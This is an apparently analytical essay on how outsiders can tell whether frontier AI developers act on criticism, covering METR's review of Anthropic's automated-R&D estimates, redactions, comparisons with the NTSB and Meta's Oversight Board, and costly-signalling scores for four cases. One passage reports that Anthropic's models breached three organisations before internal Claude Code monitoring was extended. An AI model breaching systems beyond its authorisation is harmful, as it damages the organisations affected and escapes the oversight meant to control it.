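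METR also reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly passed that level. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

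A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's private estimate suggested. The public wording, "Not yet by a factor of 2", comes close to safety-washing because it left out how near Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. The wording may still have been true, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR the document that exposed the difference and letting METR write about it.

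Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, since faster progress is what METR is worried about. But both reasons justify removing the same passages, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

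Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* it said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Secrecy may be hardest to avoid when the evidence of danger is also a recipe for making better models. One remedy would be to show the full evidence to public officials who have to keep it confidential. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

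It is too early to say what the November reviews changed. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy. Later that month the company postponed the main training of its next model. METR's findings may have contributed to that decision, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

### Why these arrangements work or fail

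| | NTSB | UK public inquiries | Oversight Board | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to reply | By law, within 90 days | None | By Meta's own promise, within 60 days | None; Anthropic has replied by choice |
| Public record | NTSB rates every response | No central record when the Lords reported | Progress reports from Meta and the board | METR's published reviews |
| Funding | Congress | The government | A trust that Meta pays into | Donations, plus access and free use of models |
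| Access to evidence | Power to subpoena | Power to compel witnesses | What Meta provides | What Anthropic provides |

British inquiries can obtain almost any evidence but still fail, because nobody has to act on their findings or explain why not. Anthropic has rewritten reports in response to METR's criticism, but METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it and publishes only what Anthropic agrees to release. A duty to reply would therefore help the inquiries most, while METR would benefit more from a legal right to evidence.

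Enforcing a legal right to information still takes some pressure. In March 2024, two months after a door plug blew out of a Boeing airliner in flight, the NTSB's chair told a Senate committee that Boeing hadn't supplied the names of employees who worked on door plugs at its factory. Boeing supplied them the same day. The NTSB already had the authority to demand the names, but a public complaint to the senators who write aviation law seems to have worked faster.

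It also matters who decides whether a reply is good enough. The FAA can't close an NTSB recommendation by declaring the matter settled. Meta, by contrast, reports which of the Oversight Board's recommendations describe work it already does, and those reports supply part of the Board's headline figure. If Anthropic took on a duty to reply, METR should be the one to mark its own objections as resolved, as it did in March.

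Secure funding is the hardest of these conditions to judge, because a body that softens its advice to protect its budget won't say so. The NTSB has a clear advantage over the Oversight Board because it doesn't depend on airlines or manufacturers for money. But public funding doesn't guarantee independence from politicians. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair before his term ended.

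### Whether acceptance rates flatter the adviser

A body can reach a high acceptance rate by recommending only what the recipient will accept. Suppose two panels each make 100 recommendations to a company. The company accepts 80 from the first panel but would have done 70 of those things anyway, so the panel changed the company's conduct ten times. It accepts only 40 from the second panel but would have done five of those anyway, so that panel changed the company's conduct 35 times despite having half the acceptance rate.

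This objection is sound, and it applies most directly to the Oversight Board's 74 per cent. It applies less to the NTSB, which keeps recommending things the FAA doesn't want to do. In 2016 it recommended requiring charter and air-taxi operators to have safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. The FAA offered a voluntary programme instead, and the aviation journalist Dan Pimentel later reported that it was still only considering a requirement. The FAA made the systems compulsory in 2024, years after a body that wanted only easy acceptances would have dropped the recommendation.

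According to an FAA fact sheet quoted by Pimentel, the FAA and the NTSB "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time". But in some of those cases the NTSB may have settled for something weaker than it asked for, or the work may not have been done yet. The refused and long-open recommendations are more informative than the percentage because they show what the NTSB kept asking for and what the FAA was unwilling to do.

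The same caution applies to the eight objections that METR withdrew in March. Anthropic met them by changing its report, which is useful but doesn't make a model safer. METR also recommended changes to Anthropic's practices, such as monitoring nearly all internal use of its programming tool, Claude Code, instead of about 10 per cent. Anthropic extended its monitoring in the summer, but only after its models had breached three organisations, so METR's advice may have had little to do with it. If Anthropic had owed METR a dated public reply in the spring, the public would know whether Anthropic had agreed to extend its monitoring, refused, or not yet decided by the time the breaches came to light.

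## Observable marks of an institution that revises its course

If Anthropic had replied only that it valued METR's advice, the public would have learned little. Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it doesn't directly make the speaker better or worse off. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim to be able even if she isn't, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

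A frontier developer's public statement that it welcomes correction is weak evidence that it does, since every developer would like the public to believe this. But when its engineers tell an outside tester which safeguard worries them most, they have little reason to lie if they want the tester to find the flaw before an attacker does.

### Costs that separate the sincere from the insincere

Actions can convince people when words can't. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which some workers produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1. It would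 cost the less productive workers 1.5, so they don't get it, but it costs the more productive workers only 0.75, so they do, and the employer is right to assume they produce more. If the employer required only 0.8 units, all the workers would get them, and the employer couldn't use education to tell them apart.

A costly signal has to burden an insincere sender more than a sincere one. A $10 million safety conference fails this test because an insincere developer could pay for it as easily as a sincere one of the same size. Letting an outside evaluator publish without permission costs less money and probably tells people more, because a developer that fixes its flaws risks brief embarrassment, while one that hides them risks repeated exposure.

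*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of greenwashing, applies Spence's idea to companies' environmental claims. It classes retrofitting an industrial process as a costly signal, and publishing a net-zero pledge or endorsing a voluntary framework as a costless one. By that standard, signing the White House accord was almost costless. But Spence was writing about job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Frontier developers deal with the same officials and customers every year, so they may suffer later for breaking a pledge, even an unenforceable one.

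### When the sender pays

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied four kinds of costly signal to AI. The political scientist Kai Quek had distinguished them by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The table's examples are adapted from the brief.

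| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A developer publicly promises to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | It builds a facility for testing models |
| Instalment costs | Later, often in stages | None | It pays for continuing outside checks on its systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some of the cost | It invests in models that people can interpret, which makes the safety checks it promised cheaper |

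In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested which kinds of costly signal people find convincing. He told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and varied the kind and size of the cost behind the threat. A cost of 10 on a ten-point scale made the threat more credible whichever kind it was. A cost of 2 helped only if the country could recover it by carrying out the threat. The experiments did not test whether people were right to be convinced, and an imaginary territorial dispute is very different from a safety framework.

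Even a convincing signal can go out of date. The CSET brief treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product as an instalment cost. By September 2026, Anthropic was ahead in the race it had once been reluctant to speed up. The delay may have accurately shown its leaders' intentions at the time but been a poor guide to what the company would do three years later.

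*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem in international politics, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government's intentions can change after it signals restraint, because officials leave or change their minds. Its power can change too, and a penalty that deters it today may look trivial once it has an overwhelming advantage. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until breaking its word became worthwhile.

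Companies present the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A $1 million fine might deter a start-up but not the large company it becomes. Instalment costs have an advantage here because they keep producing new evidence. If outside evaluators still have full access this month, that shows something about the company now, while a testing laboratory built in 2023 shows that it cared about testing then. Patell and Guest also discuss acts that remove an option instead of making it expensive. A company could do this on a small scale by giving an evaluator a document and an irrevocable right to publish it.

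### Claims that outsiders can check

Much of the discussion of such evidence in AI goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Many companies had adopted ethics principles by then, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they followed them, which encouraged accusations of ethics washing. Brundage and his co-authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. "No employee used the model before the outside tests were finished" would qualify if somebody outside the company could see the dates, but "We take testing seriously" would not.

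"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) made ten recommendations, including research on outside audits, rewards for people who report safety flaws, and more sharing of incidents. Another was that a developer measure in detail the computing power used by one project. OpenAI later showed why such measurement might be useful. In July 2023 it promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, but nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the computing power.

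Some important claims can't be verified at all, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. A company may say that its leaders would have shelved any model its panel opposed, but if the panel never opposed one, no audit can confirm the claim.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of how much an audit proves. At the lowest, which the paper equates with the best practice of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. METR's access to Anthropic since October seems closer to the second level. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A developer that calls itself "independently audited" should therefore say at which level and when it was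 audited. The paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and recommends that they lapse once their assumptions no longer hold.

### How far one mark should change an outsider's mind

A mark is an observable feature that is more likely in a responsive institution than in one that only displays humility. How much it proves depends on how much more likely. Let *p* be the probability an outsider gives to an institution being responsive before seeing the mark, *a* the chance that a responsive institution would show it, and *b* the chance that an unresponsive one would. After seeing the mark, the outsider should put the probability at

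*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table uses invented numbers and starts from a probability of 30 per cent.

| Mark | Chance if responsive (*a*) | Chance if not (*b*) | Probability if the mark is present | Probability if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 95% | 85% | 32% | 12.5% |
| Lets a critic publish unedited | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| The same, once imitators have learned to do it | 50% | 40% | 35% | 26% |

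Publishing a framework barely changes the estimated probability that an institution revises its course, because most unresponsive institutions publish one too. Not having a framework is more informative, so it seems fair to mark down a developer that lacks one but give little credit to a developer that has one. Letting a critic publish unedited more than doubles the probability, until unresponsive institutions start doing the same.

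Several marks can justify more confidence than one, but only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an outsider has seen an institution let a critic publish unedited, and puts the probability that it is responsive at 68 per cent. A second, independent mark that is three times as likely in a responsive institution as in an unresponsive one raises that probability to about 87 per cent. If every institution that lets critics publish also shows the second mark, the probability stays at 68 per cent.

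People will disagree about these numbers, and nobody has measured them for real institutions. The calculation is still useful because an outsider has to estimate *b* to do it, a step both admirers and cynics tend to skip. An admirer impressed by a company's panel hasn't asked how many unresponsive companies also have one. A cynic who says any company would have delayed that launch is claiming that *b* is nearly as high as *a*, and ought to be able to name some companies that wouldn't have delayed it.

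### Marks before a decision

Eight marks seem worth looking for. Three of them concern what an institution does before it decides.

A responsive institution can often say in advance what would change its mind. A useful statement names a result, a date and a person, such as "The head of safety will stop the release if testers get past the filters in more than two of 100 attempts by 1 March." As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that states how much risk it will accept also makes any later weakening visible. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25 per cent on this. A company can fake the mark by choosing a condition it knows won't occur, such as a threshold its next model won't come close to reaching. The test is also likely to wrongly flag an institution that faces a new danger and doesn't yet know what evidence to expect, though that institution could at least set a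 date for deciding.

Under the symmetry test, doubt should slow an institution's own releases as well as regulation. An outsider can look for a launch that the company postponed or narrowed because its tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to selected partners comes close. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a version it didn't intend to release to the public. But Anthropic was responding to hacking abilities the model had already demonstrated, which is easier than acting on a doubt. A company could also fake this mark by citing caution when the product was really delayed because it was unfinished or too expensive to run. And a company that launches on time may have had good safeguards ready, so an outsider shouldn't expect every doubt to cause a delay.

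People can check whether a company consulted its advisers before a decision by comparing when the advisers received the evidence with when the company became committed. That commitment may come when the company promises the product to customers, rather than at launch. A company can fake early consultation by asking its panel about a minor feature while making the main decision elsewhere. Comparing these dates can also give false alarms in emergencies, because a developer that finds a serious security flaw should fix it first and ask its advisers afterwards.

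### Marks in the treatment of critics

Freedom for outsiders to publish is probably the most informative of the eight marks, but it depends on the terms of the contract, including who chooses the questions, whether the company can veto the report, and whether the evaluator may say that something is missing. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that the public can rarely see these terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. A company can let an evaluator write freely about everything except the evidence that matters, or pick one who is unlikely to object. The paper's proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Some redactions are still justified, because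 no evaluator should publish a working method for making a biological weapon.

A public log of criticisms and replies would extend a company's duty to reply so that it covers any serious critic. The log should record each criticism in the critic's own words, the date, the answer and the reasons. Someone outside the company should decide when the matter is closed. A company could still fill the log with easy complaints and leave out the hard ones.

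A company could now use AI to produce thoughtful-sounding replies with little effort. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who show their ability through the quality of their work. If AI saves the less able more effort than it saves the able, imitation becomes easier, and observers may no longer be able to tell the two groups apart. The difference in effort can grow again once the able use AI too, so the model doesn't imply that every written signal becomes worthless. But a well-argued reply is weaker evidence than it used to be unless it commits the company to something. Critics can use AI too, and a small regulator that answers only some of 10,000 machine-written complaints may simply be short of staff.

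A company's treatment of its critics after they object is harder to stage. An outsider can check a year later whether the employee who objected still attends decision-making meetings, and whether the evaluator who published a bad result still has access. A company might let a critic keep her title and salary but stop inviting her to those meetings. One departure proves little, because people also leave for ordinary reasons and a company may rightly dismiss somebody who is careless with dangerous information. Several departures in a row, each soon after an objection, are harder to explain in these ways.

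CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that some signals are unintentional, and these are often the hardest to fake. A resignation letter or an executive's testimony under oath can reveal how a company treats objections when it hasn't arranged what outsiders see.

### Marks left by a change of course

A reasoned change log shows the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change. Ideally, it also shows what the old rule would have required for the next model. A company can fake such a log by explaining dozens of trivial edits at length and calling the important one a clarification. Readers should therefore compare the old and new documents themselves, starting with the verbs, the numbers and the names of the people who decide. A company may legitimately withhold a reason that would expose a weakness in its defences, but it could still say that this is why.

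One mark is a reversal made at a loss, as when a developer withdraws a profitable model, refunds customers or falls months behind a competitor. The evidence is stronger when the loss is large for the company's size and when an argument, rather than an accident, prompted the reversal. A company can fake this mark by cancelling a failing project and calling it a sacrifice. An institution that decides well the first time will have little to reverse, so a lack of such reversals shouldn't count heavily against it.

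### Four cases scored

The table applies the eight marks to four cases. Each column covers only the decision in its heading, so Anthropic's column leaves out Mythos. "Unknown" means that the public record has no information on that mark. The accord's column mostly describes what its text requires, since the signatories have hardly begun to carry it out.

| Mark | Axon's Taser drones | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | White House accord |
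|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said in advance what would change the decision | Unknown | Partly | No | No |
| Let doubt slow its own product | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Consulted outsiders before deciding | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Left outsiders free to publish | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Kept a public log of criticisms and replies | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | No |
| Let critics keep their posts and access | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
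| Gave reasons for each change | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Unknown |
| Reversed course at a cost | Partly | No | Yes | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. Anthropic gets a "yes" for giving reasons, although it left a few deletions unexplained. It gets another for its treatment of critics because METR had more access in the autumn than when it criticised the company in the spring, but little is known about employees who objected. Axon gets a "no" on the same mark because it lost its critics, although it didn't dismiss them. Nine board members resigned because the company had gone ahead without them.

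Anthropic's rewrite scores well on explanation but badly on the two marks that would have required the company to give something up. OpenAI's pauses show the opposite pattern, since the company lost training time and a release but never told outsiders what it would need to see before resuming work. Adding up the "yes" entries would hide this difference and give every mark the same weight, although some prove much more than others.

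OpenAI's costly reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because the pauses followed public accidents. Suppose 90 per cent of responsive companies would have paused after such an accident, and 60 per cent of unresponsive ones. Seeing the pause should then raise the probability that a company is responsive from 30 per cent to only 39 per cent. Axon's pause is weaker evidence for a similar reason, since it came after most of the ethics board had publicly resigned.

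The accord shows none of these marks, so a company's signature alone gives people almost no reason to change their minds about that company. The companies that signed may still be responsive, and an auditor they hire might turn out to be excellent.

### Good conduct that nobody sees

Ten of the 32 entries are "unknown", and reading them all as "no" would be a mistake. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies themselves disclosed, partly out of fairness, because this left each company in control of its score. The rule suits a study of disclosure, but an outsider judging conduct should count silence against a company, though less than a confirmed failure.

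Suppose 80 per cent of responsive companies and 20 per cent of unresponsive ones have a panel that can stop a release, and half of the companies with such a panel disclose it. An outsider who thinks a company has a 30 per cent chance of being responsive, and hears nothing about a panel, should lower that estimate to 22 per cent. Learning that the company has no panel should lower it to 10 per cent instead. If companies almost never disclosed their panels, silence would barely change the estimate.

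A company that dislikes being judged on what it hasn't disclosed can usually disclose more. Wang and colleagues think companies could release at least some additional information without harming their finances, reputation or security. They suggest that signatories of a pledge report six months later on what they did about each commitment.

### Criticism that is wrong

An institution needs to be able to tell good criticism from bad, so none of the eight marks measures how often it gives in to its critics. Once people know who was right, they can use a log to study whether the institution told the two apart.

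Suppose two companies each receive 20 criticisms, and two years later it is clear that eight were right and 12 were wrong. Each company acted on nine.

| | Acted on, of 8 that were right | Acted on, of 12 that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 7 | 2 |
| Company B | 4 | 5 |

Both companies accept 45 per cent of objections, but only Company A responds to their quality. Company B is barely more likely to act on a good objection than a bad one.

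This comparison takes years, and for the most serious dangers it may never give an answer. If a critic says a safeguard would fail against a skilled attacker and no skilled attacker tries, nobody learns who was right. The company's reasons are then the best evidence available, and people have to judge them as arguments.

### Institutions that learn the list

Publishing a list of marks shows insincere institutions what to imitate. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company can fake a signal of good intentions, how the signal's meaning depends on context, and how perverse incentives change that meaning. Safety frameworks have already lost much of their meaning as signals. Publishing one set a developer apart in 2023, when few companies had one, but California now requires them of large developers.

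Outsiders can slow this down by checking things that a company can't easily prepare. An evaluator could pick three of last year's releases at random and ask for the panel's papers, the objections and the replies. This would probably expose a company that had documented only its best decision. Somebody would also have to check the evaluators, since a company may find it easier to capture its auditor than to improve its conduct. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, under standards that the government approves. They also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and oversight of the auditors presumably could too.

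Imitating some marks does less harm than imitating others. In his job-market example, Spence assumed that education doesn't make workers more productive, so if all of them got it, the employer would learn nothing and the workers would have wasted their money. Letting outsiders publish their findings is useful even if a company does it only to look responsive. People learn less about the company's character, but they still find out what is wrong with its models, and the company may have to fix it. They would learn much less from a well-written change log.
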